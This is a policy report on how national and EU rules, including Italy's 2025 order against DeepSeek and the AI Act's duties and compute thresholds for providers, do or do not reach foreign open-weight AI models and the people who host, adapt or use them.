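# Foreign open-weight AI models and the limits of national AI safety rules

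## What open-weight models are and why national rules struggle to reach them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights for anyone to download. The weights are numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training a model takes a great deal of computing power, but the finished weights are easy to copy. Anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model, usually without the developer knowing.

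Developers of closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, keep the weights on their own servers. Users reach the models through an app, a website or an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. Open-weight models also differ from fully open-source models, whose developers release the training data and code as well. Luong (2026) notes in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, that most models people call open are only open-weight. Outsiders can run and alter these models, but they cannot rebuild them from scratch or see the training data.

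Many of the most popular open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba (which publishes Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM). These models perform nearly as well as the best American closed models. National safety rules normally work by placing requirements on a company that the government can fine or shut out of the market. Such rules are hard to enforce against these companies, which may have no office, assets or staff in the countries where people use their models.

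### From the developer to the user

Kimi K3 is an example of how a developer distributes an open-weight model. Moonshot first offered it on 16 July 2026, only through its own platform. On 27 July it put the weights on Hugging Face, a model hub (a website that stores models for download). Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size as 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights) in a 1.56-terabyte file.

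Few organisations own the hardware to run a file of that size, so most customers go to a host, a company that runs the model on its own servers and charges for access. On the day the weights came out, Willison counted seven companies selling K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Moonshot has reason to want such hosts. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) records that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3's debut because demand exceeded its serving capacity.

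Other people fine-tune the model before they use it, which means training it further on a smaller set of new examples, such as a company's past conversations with customers. This usually takes far less computation than the original training. The result is called a derivative, and its maker can upload it to a hub under a new name. According to Luong, the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025 was a derivative that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, made by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's Qwen models to write captions for videos. ByteDance's name for it, Tarsier2-Recap-7b, does not mention Qwen.

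The deployer is next in the chain. This is the business that builds the model into a product. Lindy, a San Francisco startup that sells AI assistants for email and calendars, moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4 in June 2026. In NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, its founder said that DeepSeek was ten times cheaper than the Anthropic models Lindy had used, which had cost the company more than its payroll. Larger companies such as Airbnb also use Chinese models. The customer is last in the chain and may not know which model sorted their inbox.

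A product's provenance, the record of which model it came from and who made that model, can disappear at any of these steps. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party began a joint investigation of Chinese models in April 2026. The Homeland Security Committee compares the problem with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress paid carriers billions of dollars to remove. But a model that someone has downloaded, adapted, renamed and passed into other products is much harder to find than a radio on a cell tower.

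### Three ways to use a Chinese model

The law treats the same model differently depending on where it runs.

Some people use the developer's own app or API, which sends whatever they type to the developer's servers. This may be the only way to use a new model at first. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to API customers on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face. A developer that runs a service has accounts, payments and perhaps an app store listing, all of which a foreign regulator can act on.

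Others buy access to the same weights from a host in their own country. NPR found that many American users of Chinese models do this to keep their data in the United States. This addresses most of the privacy concerns about the Chinese app, but it doesn't fix problems such as weak safeguards or a tendency to avoid topics that Beijing censors, because those are in the weights themselves.

The remaining option is to run the weights on one's own machine, so no data has to leave the building. Whether this is feasible depends heavily on the model's size. In a review of activity on its own site, Hugging Face (2026) found that the median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, small enough for an ordinary laptop. Kimi K3 is almost 7,000 times larger. For now, a government worried about the most capable models has a fairly short list of hosts and well-equipped companies to deal with,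 while small models are in practice too numerous to count.

| Way of use | Who holds the data | Whom an authority can order to stop | What the order would achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app or API | The developer, on its servers | The developer, if it will comply; otherwise app stores and network operators at home | Closes the service to most local users; copies of the weights keep running |
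| Weights run by a domestic host | The host | The host | Ends that host's sales; customers can switch to another host, perhaps abroad, or run the weights themselves |
| Weights run on the user's own machine | The user | The user, if the authority can find them | Stops one copy |

An order against a Chinese app can therefore succeed completely as a data protection measure and still leave the model as available as before.

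### Why the moment of release matters

Safety rules for advanced models tend to put their main duties on the developer before release, including testing the model for dangerous abilities, assessing the risks, and documenting how it works and what it should not do. The developer chose the training data, and at that stage only the developer can change the model or hold it back. For example, Moonshot says it cut hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). A host that receives the finished file has no equivalent step. It can filter the model's inputs and outputs on its own servers, but those filters do not apply to anyone else who has the file.

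A company with a closed model keeps some control after release, since it can watch for misuse, suspend accounts, and correct or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights gives up most of that control. Open-weight models have "no undo button", according to *Beyond the Binary* (2025), a report by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels. People can copy and redistribute the weights indefinitely, and they can fine-tune away the developer's safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of removing them from a recent Z.ai model at a few thousand dollars of computing. *Beyond the Binary* also cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the change.

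The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act. Because open-weight models are so difficult to monitor after release, the Code encourages their developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the people who will build on the models.

These measures depend on a developer the government can compel. If the developer is out of reach, the government cannot make it run tests, share information about training that only it has, or delay a release. The government can still learn something useful by testing the weights once they are public, but by then other people have copies. A bad result could justify a warning or an order to hosts, but not a recall, because no one can retrieve all the copies already downloaded.

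Licence terms do little to fill the gap. Özcan and colleagues point to the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. The developer was American and the alleged users were Chinese, so the problem is not limited to Chinese models. It arises whenever weights reach a country where restrictions on their use cannot be enforced.

The fact that a released model cannot be recalled matters more for some users than for others. Hugging Face reports that engagement with an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. Most users soon switch to a newer model, so a government that could influence a developer's next release would influence much of the use that follows. But someone who wants a model for an attack can keep using an old copy as long as it is good enough for that purpose.

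### How widely people use them

Adoption figures for Alibaba's Qwen models vary, partly because they come from different dates and partly because they define a derivative differently. Luong counted more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face in March 2026. Hugging Face's own figure that month was more than 113,000, or over 200,000 counting every model tagged Qwen. A later Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, put the count at 151,448 by August, with roughly 180 to 210 more added each day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000. Luong's count includes compressed copies and small add-ons as well as fine-tuned models, so it better reflects how often people rework Qwen than how many separate products contain it.

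Chinese models also lead in downloads. Luong counted seven Chinese models in Hugging Face's top ten between 8 November and 8 December 2025, and Hugging Face put their share of all downloads over the year to March 2026 at 41%, the largest of any country. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's models in six months, against 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's in 2026. But download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Hugging Face acknowledges that automated systems inflate the counts for small models, while a host may download a large model once and serve thousands of customers from it.

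Traffic through hosts is a closer measure of actual use. OpenRouter told NPR that DeepSeek's share on its platform rose from around 9% in January 2026 to nearly 20% by July. But OpenRouter's customers shop around among models, so its shares probably overstate how common Chinese models are in the wider economy.

The claim that 80% of American startups use Chinese models, often repeated in policy papers and news reports, is based on one investor's impression. The Economist quoted Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in 2025. Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* reproduces his remark, which concerned companies in his venture portfolio: "I'd say 80% chance [they are] using a Chinese open-source model." By March 2026, the remark had become a rough estimate in Luong's paper that 80% of US startups build on Chinese base models. *Asserting American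 Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), an April policy paper from Casado's own firm, more narrowly gives 80% as the share "among developers building with open source tools". That wording excludes everyone who builds only on closed models. If, hypothetically, a quarter of startups built on open models and 80% of those used Chinese ones, the share of all startups would be 20%.

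Nobody has a reliable count of Chinese open-weight model use across the American economy. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that American businesses already use these models widely and that much of this use is hard to track, as one would expect when a model's origin is so easily lost.

### What the licences require

A licence sets the terms on which others may use a developer's weights, and early Chinese licences imposed few conditions. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 under terms that allowed free copying and broad reuse. Moonshot has since set stricter terms. Its July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently. The K3 licence of July 2026 goes further. As Willison quotes it, a company that sells access to models as a service must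 reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 or its derivatives commercially, if the company and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over any twelve months.

That threshold is low enough to cover nearly every cloud company that resells models, according to the newsletter Interconnected. Companies that run K3 only for their own purposes should still pay nothing.

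The change affects regulation as well as Moonshot's income. A host that only downloads a file has no dealings with the Chinese developer. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, as saying it is unclear whether American courts would let the government prohibit that. A host that signs a contract and shares its revenue is doing business with a foreign company, which existing sanctions and trade powers reach more easily. If other Chinese developers adopt similar terms, governments will gain leverage over the large hosts but not over people who run the weights privately.

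### The positions and the disputed questions

Governments, companies and researchers have proposed six main responses, and many of them favour more than one:

- hold the foreign developer to local law, whether or not it has a local office;
- regulate the people at home who store, host, adapt or use the model;
- keep foreign models out of government devices and contracts;
- bar models from adversary nations altogether;
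- test every capable model, whatever its origin;
- leave weights open and compete with better domestic models.

Much of the disagreement between them comes down to three questions:

1. How dangerous are these models, compared with the closed and open models that people could use instead?
2. Can a government enforce restrictions on files that anyone can copy? Interconnects argues that the United States lacks the tools, the incentives and the culture to keep foreign digital goods out.
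3. If capable foreign weights are available anyway, is there still a case for imposing safety duties on developers at home?

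## Holding the foreign developer to local law: Italy's order against DeepSeek

Some regulators require a foreign AI developer, like any other company, to follow the law of a country where it offers a service, even if it has no office there. The European Union wrote this principle into the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its law on the use of personal data. Article 3(2)(a) covers a company outside the EU that processes the data of people inside it while offering them goods or services, whether or not they pay.

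Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, applied this rule to DeepSeek in January 2025. In *DeepSeek One Year Later*, a review of how governments responded to the company, Christakis and Raj (2026) call the result the first ban by a Western authority.

### Three days in January 2025

DeepSeek released its app worldwide on 15 January 2025, and millions of people downloaded it within two weeks. Altroconsumo, an Italian consumer organisation, complained to the Garante about how the service handled personal data, according to D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing of Italian users' personal data*.

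On 28 January the Garante wrote to the two companies that run the service, Hangzhou DeepSeek and its subsidiary Beijing DeepSeek. According to *IA* (2025), the Garante's press release of the same day, the authority asked what personal data the companies collected, where they got it, why they needed it, on what legal basis they used it, and whether they kept it on servers in China. It also asked what data they had used to train the model and, if they had scraped personal data from websites, how they had informed the people concerned. The companies had 20 days to answer.

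DeepSeek replied the next day. It told the Garante that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to its handling of personal data. The Garante called this reply "entirely unsatisfactory" in a second press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). On 30 January it ordered both companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy and opened a full investigation.

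### Why the Garante decided that EU law applied

Before issuing the order, officials checked DeepSeek's claims. The app had indeed gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still opened in Italy. The site displayed a notice attributing problems with new registrations to large-scale attacks, and existing users could log in as usual. In the order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the Garante reasoned briefly that Article 3(2)(a) applied because the companies "unquestionably" offered the service to people in Italy.

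Whether the GDPR applied to DeepSeek was open to argument. The regulation's preamble says that a website is not covered merely because people in the EU can open it. The company must intend to serve them, and using a local language or currency is one sign that it does. DeepSeek's privacy policy was only in English, and the company did not advertise in Italy. But it had offered its app in the Italian stores and withdrew it only after the Garante's letter arrived, which is hard to reconcile with never having entered the market. Regulators in Berlin had a simpler case because DeepSeek offered its app in German, as The Decoder's *Deepseek faces possible removal from German app stores* reported. According to Christakis and Raj, every data protection authority that considered DeepSeek's argument rejected it.

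In April 2025 the Garante relied on the same provision in a decision against an American chatbot company, so the rule is not aimed at China.

Having no office in the EU also exposed DeepSeek to more regulators. When a company has its European headquarters in Ireland, for example, the Irish authority leads on its cross-border cases. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so each national regulator can act within its own territory. Regulators or consumer groups in a dozen other EU countries took up DeepSeek's data practices within weeks.

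The Garante found these breaches:

| GDPR provision | What it requires | What the Garante found |
|---|---|---|
| Article 31 | Cooperation with the authority | The reply left the main questions unanswered |
| Articles 12, 13 and 14 | Clear information about the use of personal data | The privacy policy was incomplete and only in English |
| Article 6 | A legal basis for each use of the data | The policy did not give the basis for each use |
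| Chapter III | Rights for users, such as access and erasure | The missing information affected people's ability to use these rights |
| Article 32 | Secure processing | DeepSeek stored the data in China, without the safeguards the GDPR requires |
| Article 27 | A representative in the EU, appointed in writing | DeepSeek had none |

A company could correct most of these faults in a few weeks with a lawyer and a translator. Storage in China would be harder to correct, because the company might have to move the data and the computers that process it.

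The Garante issued the order under Article 58(2)(f), which lets an authority impose a temporary or definitive limitation on processing, including a ban. It chose a definitive limitation, with no end date, although its investigation had only just begun. The order took effect as soon as DeepSeek received it. The Garante did not fine DeepSeek, but it warned that ignoring the order could lead to criminal penalties under Italian law and a fine under the GDPR, which allows up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

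### What the order stopped

The order covers the personal data of people in Italy that the two companies process through the DeepSeek service. As D'Ottavio explains, they may not collect, use or store this data until they have dealt with the Garante's concerns.

The order did not restrict the weights. DeepSeek's model and code remained free for anyone to use and modify, as the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen pointed out. Italians who ran R1 on their own computers or through an Italian host sent nothing to DeepSeek, so the Garante had no processing by DeepSeek to limit. A host would have its own GDPR duties to its customers, but the order was not addressed to it.

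Even the service stopped only in part. The Garante's *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026), its report to parliament, describes how hard it was to deliver the order. The Italian embassy in Beijing passed it to the Chinese foreign ministry but warned that it could not guarantee cooperation from the Chinese authorities. The companies' response was the Garante's only confirmation that they had received the order. They told the authority that they could not block access from Italy for technical reasons. The Garante counts the removal of the app as partial compliance, which is a generous reading because DeepSeek had removed the app before the Garante issued the order.

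DeepSeek's website was still open in Italy on 10 December 2025, more than ten months after the order, when officials from the country's competition authority, the AGCM, tested the chatbot for a case of their own. They asked it in Italian how it was and had it explain Pythagoras's theorem. Their later decision, AGCM (2025), also casts doubt on DeepSeek's technical excuse, because it records the company's promise to show its terms of use in Italian whenever it detects an Italian IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. A company that can recognise Italian connections can refuse most of them, though some users would get round the block with a VPN, which disguises their location.

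The case was apparently still open in mid-2026. The Garante's annual report, which came out in July, mentions no fine or closing decision. It adds that the Greek, Austrian and French authorities have opened inquiries into the same companies, and that a European task force is still discussing them. A regulation tracker, Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*, shows no formal step after 30 January 2025. The order seems to have still been in force in mid-2026, though Italians could still use the service at the end of 2025.

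### Warnings about false answers

The AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, had opened its case in April 2025. It objected that DeepSeek did not properly warn users about hallucinations, the false or invented statements that AI models sometimes produce. DeepSeek's only warning was a line in English describing the output as "for reference only".

This time DeepSeek took part in the case. It asked to see the file, attended a hearing and offered commitments, which it revised twice. On 16 December 2025 the AGCM made them binding and closed the case without finding an infringement. DeepSeek agreed to put a permanent warning in Italian under the chat box and on the registration page, and to add another to answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine and law. It also agreed to translate its terms of use, which the AGCM believed would be the first time the site had been adapted for a single country.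 If DeepSeek breaks these commitments, it faces a fine of between €10,000 and €10 million. The warnings were in place by the end of April 2026, according to the AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026).

DeepSeek also promised to reduce its models' hallucinations by filtering out poor-quality training data, training the models further on specialised questions and answers, and giving them access to current outside sources. Of all its commitments to the AGCM, this comes closest to regulating a model. Better training would carry over to any weights DeepSeek publishes later, whereas the banners exist only on its own site and app. But the decision does not state how large the improvement must be, so a breach would be hard to prove.

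The two Italian cases are hard to reconcile. The Garante has ordered DeepSeek to stop handling the data of anyone in Italy, while the AGCM has bound it to serve Italian users better, including by showing them warnings. If DeepSeek fully obeyed the Garante, nobody in Italy would see those warnings.

### Berlin's appeal to the app stores

In Germany, the office of Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek on 6 May 2025 to withdraw its app from the German app stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for such transfers. DeepSeek ignored the request, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Google Told DeepSeek App Is Illegal in Germany* (2025). On 27 June, Kamp's office reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

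The commissioner used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which lets anyone report illegal content to a platform. The platform must review the report and decide what to do, but it does not have to agree. Apple and Google left the app up, and Christakis and Raj found it still available in Germany in January 2026. Regulators normally punish GDPR violations with fines, and heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* noted that a block would have been new. A fine would have been hard to collect from a company with no branch in the EU.

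Berlin's case also has a legal weakness. Kamp relied on the GDPR's rules for transferring data to countries outside the EU, arguing that DeepSeek had not shown that data in China has equivalent protection. Christakis and Raj point to guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together. Under that guidance, a foreign company that collects data directly from its users is not making a "transfer" in this sense. The Garante avoided the problem by treating storage in China as a security failure. If a specialist can dispute the complaint's legal basis, it is understandable that Apple and Google did not act on it. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions whether app stores should judge such disputes at all.

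### South Korea's suspension and return

DeepSeek cooperated most fully with South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC). The PIPC sent it questions on 31 January 2025, a day after the Italian order. DeepSeek admitted that it had not taken Korean privacy law into account when it launched. It halted new downloads of the app from 15 February on the PIPC's recommendation, but people who already had it could keep using it.

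The PIPC reported on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to companies in China and the United States without proper consent (MLex, *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers*, 2025). The data included the text of users' prompts, and one recipient was an affiliate of ByteDance. By then DeepSeek had already given users a way to keep their prompts out of training, written a privacy policy in Korean, introduced age checks and stopped sending prompts to the ByteDance affiliate.

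The PIPC recommended further steps, including deleting the prompts already sent. Under Korean law, a company that accepts such recommendations within ten days is treated as if it had received a formal correction order, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). A PIPC official told reporters that DeepSeek could then decide when to resume downloads, Asia Business Daily reported. DeepSeek resumed them on 28 April, about ten weeks after the suspension. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes partial acceptance, while Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek accepted the recommendations. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* marks the case as concluded in November 2025.

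### What made DeepSeek cooperate

Christakis and Raj offer three reasons for the contrast between South Korea and Europe. The PIPC had a record of tough enforcement, Korean law required a more accountable local representative, and Korea may have mattered more to DeepSeek commercially than any single European country. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* supports the point about enforcement. It describes an earlier case, over data that the payment company Kakao Pay had sent to China, in which the PIPC ordered the deletion of an AI model. The point about representatives is less convincing, because Korea tightened that rule in April 2025 and Christakis and Raj themselves say DeepSeek appointed a representative in February.

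In Italy, DeepSeek cooperated with the AGCM, which could fine it at most €10 million, and defied the Garante, which could fine it at least twice as much, so fear of penalties cannot explain the difference. The authorities' demands seem to have mattered more. The AGCM asked for warnings and translations, which DeepSeek could add while keeping its service running. DeepSeek also complied with a single, specific demand from Greece's data protection authority, which ordered it on 21 May 2025 to appoint an EU representative. Within a week, it had named a firm in Vienna. The PIPC did ask DeepSeek to suspend downloads, but it also gave the company a list of corrections and a way to restore them. The Garante told DeepSeek to stop serving Italy immediately, with no end date.

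This is an inference from a handful of cases, and DeepSeek has not explained its choices. It had fewer than 200 employees when R1 came out, so some of its silence may have been due to disorganisation.

How well an order works also depends on the company's stake in the market. When the Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI changed its privacy notices and gave users a way to keep their data out of training, and the Garante lifted the ban within weeks. DeepSeek offered its chatbot for free in Italy and had no office there, so the Garante had little to withhold or seize.

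### Protecting data and controlling a model

Holding foreign developers to local law makes the most sense when a regulator wants to protect people who use the developer's own service. The law already exists, it applies to American and Chinese companies alike, and in Korea it changed what DeepSeek did with users' prompts. Removing an app has some effect even when the developer resists, because it makes the service harder for new users to find.

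However, none of the breaches the Garante found concerns what the model can do, and a harmless chatbot with the same privacy policy would have broken the same rules. If DeepSeek appointed a representative, translated its privacy policy and moved its Italian users' data to a server in Milan, the Garante would have little reason to keep the order, and the model would return with its abilities and safeguards unchanged.

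Data protection law can sometimes apply to a model because of the data used to train it. The Garante asked about scraped data in its first letter, and the Kakao Pay case led to an order to delete a model. But an order to delete R1 would have removed only DeepSeek's own copy. Luxembourg's authority did address the model files directly, advising people in February 2025 not to install them on their systems, but the warning had no legal force.

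Christakis and Raj conclude that regulators failed to slow DeepSeek's spread worldwide. They cite a US government finding that downloads of its models from Hugging Face rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release. This is not a fair test of the Italian order, because the Garante never tried to stop these downloads. Christakis and Raj also credit regulators, along with bans on official devices and company restrictions, with keeping DeepSeek's share low in the West. That is plausible but hard to confirm, since Western users had many other chatbots to choose from. A comparison between Italy, where the app disappeared, and Germany, where it stayed, would be better evidence.

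The Garante had no law that regulated the model itself. As Romano points out in *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation*, the duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, six months after the order.

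## The EU AI Act: duties on foreign developers and on Europeans who adapt or use their models

The EU's AI Act now covers the models themselves. It puts most of its duties for general-purpose AI models on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Other companies also have duties if they retrain a model heavily, build it into a product or use it in their work. EU regulators can therefore enforce the Act against a software company in Lyon that built its product on a foreign model, even though the model's developer in Hangzhou may be able to ignore them.

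The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide much of the detail about who counts as a provider. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission, through its AI Office, is solely responsible for enforcing these rules against model providers, and it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. This is simpler than enforcement under data protection law, where regulators in many countries responded separately to DeepSeek's practices.

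### When a model enters the EU market

The Act applies to providers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A company does this when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing. The Commission's examples include offering a model through an API, an app or a cloud service, and uploading it for the first time to a public hub for direct download in the EU. The developer remains the provider when someone else owns the hub, so the provider of Kimi K3 is Moonshot, not Hugging Face.

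DeepSeek told the Garante that it had never entered the Italian market. That argument would be much weaker under the AI Act. A company that has put its weights on Hugging Face has probably already placed a model on the EU market, even if it withdraws its app from Italian stores and blocks Italian visitors.

The position is less clear for hubs that mainly serve another country. If a Chinese developer uploads its weights only to ModelScope, a Chinese hub, and a Dutch company downloads them there, the developer could argue that it never supplied the EU. But if the Dutch company builds the model into an AI system and sells that system in the EU, then under the Commission's guidelines the model counts as being on the EU market from then on, and the Chinese developer is normally its provider.

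These duties apply only to general-purpose models. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video, and its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that much computation. A model with 406 million parameters, the median size of those downloaded from Hugging Face in 2025, would usually fall below this threshold. A large model that can do only one thing, such as transcribe speech, would usually be excluded too.

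### What the provider must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model starts with four duties under Article 53. It must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give this to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. And it must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

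Article 54 also requires providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it before they place a model on the market. The representative gives the AI Office someone to contact, which the Garante lacked when it had to send its order through the Italian embassy in Beijing.

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The extra time covers DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, but not Kimi K3.

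A provider is exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The reasoning is that such a release already makes the model fairly transparent. But publishing weights reveals little about the training data, so the copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory.

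| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Same model under a qualifying open-source licence | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
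| Risk assessment, testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

For a foreign developer, the most important exemption may be the one from appointing a representative in the EU. A Chinese company that releases a mid-sized model under a permissive licence must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, but it need not have anyone in Europe whom the Commission can ask for them.

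### How a paid licence forfeits the exemption

To qualify for the exemption, an open-weight model must have a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute it without paying. The licence may require users to credit the developer or to keep similar terms when they redistribute the model, and it may include proportionate safety restrictions. It cannot limit use to research, require a further licence once a product passes a certain number of users, or make companies buy a separate commercial licence for particular uses. The European Commission also rules out dual licensing, in which academics use a model for free and businesses pay.

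DeepSeek's permissive terms for R1 would probably qualify. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 almost certainly don't, because large companies that sell access to the model must first reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. The older Kimi K2 licence is harder to classify. It required products to display the model's name, which looks like a demand for credit, but the requirement applied only to very large products.

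A developer can sell optional services alongside a free model without losing the exemption, but it can't offer the model only through its own paid platform. Moonshot has offered new Kimi models only that way for their first week or two, so they could not qualify during that time even if it later released the weights under a better licence.

By charging hosts, Moonshot therefore gives up an exemption from paperwork and must appoint a representative in the EU. This may make no difference for its largest models, since the exemption does not apply to models in the Act's strictest class.

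### The largest models

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Providers of models presumed to pose them must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or reasonably foreseeing that they will, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025).

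Releasing a model's weights does not exempt its provider from any of this. A provider can try to show that its model is less capable than the computation suggests, but the Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe enough to leave the class. That is sensible for open-weight models in particular, because users can remove the safeguards. The cybersecurity duty suits these models less well, because it is partly meant to prevent theft of the weights, which the developer has already published.

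DeepSeek-V3 shows how the threshold works. Engineers usually estimate training computation by multiplying a model's parameters by the tokens (fragments of words) it processes in training, and then by six. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter when the model processes a token and four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust the weights. V3 uses only some of its parameters for any given token, so only these "active" parameters count. DeepSeek's technical report gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

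6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a third of the systemic-risk threshold. A model trained on the same amount of data would need about 113 billion active parameters to reach it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total and may well exceed the threshold, but that depends on how many of them are active and how much data Moonshot used.

Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the Act, treats about 70 billion parameters as equivalent to the threshold. That is a poor guide to models built like V3, which has 671 billion parameters in total and is still below the threshold.

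The Commission mostly relies on developers to report how much computation they used to train a model. It can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, based on the model's capabilities or impact. This is useful when a foreign developer publishes no figures, because the AI Office can download the weights and test the model itself. Designation would place the developer under the Act's strictest duties, but would not make those duties easier to enforce abroad.

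### If the developer excludes Europe

A foreign developer can sometimes avoid becoming a model's provider by excluding its distribution and use in the EU. The exclusion must be made "in a clear and unequivocal way" and cover use inside other companies' products. If another company nevertheless builds the model into an AI system for the EU market, that company becomes the model's provider. Tencent, for example, has excluded the EU by releasing models in its Hunyuan family under a licence that does not apply there.

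Suppose a ten-person company in Lyon builds an assistant for insurance brokers on a model whose licence forbids use in the EU. Although the company has trained nothing, it must now give the Commission documentation on how the model was trained and tested, and publish a summary of the training data. Most of this information is available only to the developer. The open-source exemption is unlikely to help, because the licence does not let everyone use the model freely. If the model is in the systemic-risk class, the company would also have to evaluate it for dangers such as help with cyberattacks, and report serious incidents. It may also be in breach of the developer's licence.

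In practice the company should choose another model, which is probably what the Commission wants. The rule ensures that every general-purpose model in a product sold in the EU has someone responsible for it whom EU regulators can reach. But it does this by letting the developer, which knows most about the model, add a sentence to the licence that transfers its duties to a company that knows very little about it. A small firm that doesn't read the licence closely could become a model provider without noticing.

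### The one-third rule for companies that modify a model

Fine-tuning a model can also turn a company into a provider, but only if the change is big enough, and the Act doesn't specify how big. In its guidelines, the European Commission looks for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original training.

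For DeepSeek-V3, the threshold of one third of the original training compute is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that fine-tunes all of V3 on one billion tokens, a large collection of text for most businesses, uses about 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.007% of the original training compute. It would have to fine-tune on nearly 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

| Training run, for a model the size of V3 | Tokens | FLOP |
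|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's original training | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| One-third threshold | 4.9 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Fallback threshold, if the original computation were unknown | 150 billion | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Fine-tuning by a business, for example | 1 billion | 2.2 × 10^20 |

The fallback applies when modifiers don't know how much computation the original developer used and can't estimate it. They compare their own computation with a third of 10^23 FLOP, or with a third of 10^25 if the original is a systemic-risk model. A developer that keeps its figure secret can therefore lower the threshold for its European users, in this example by a factor of about 33. Even then, the business in the table would use only 1/150 of the threshold amount.

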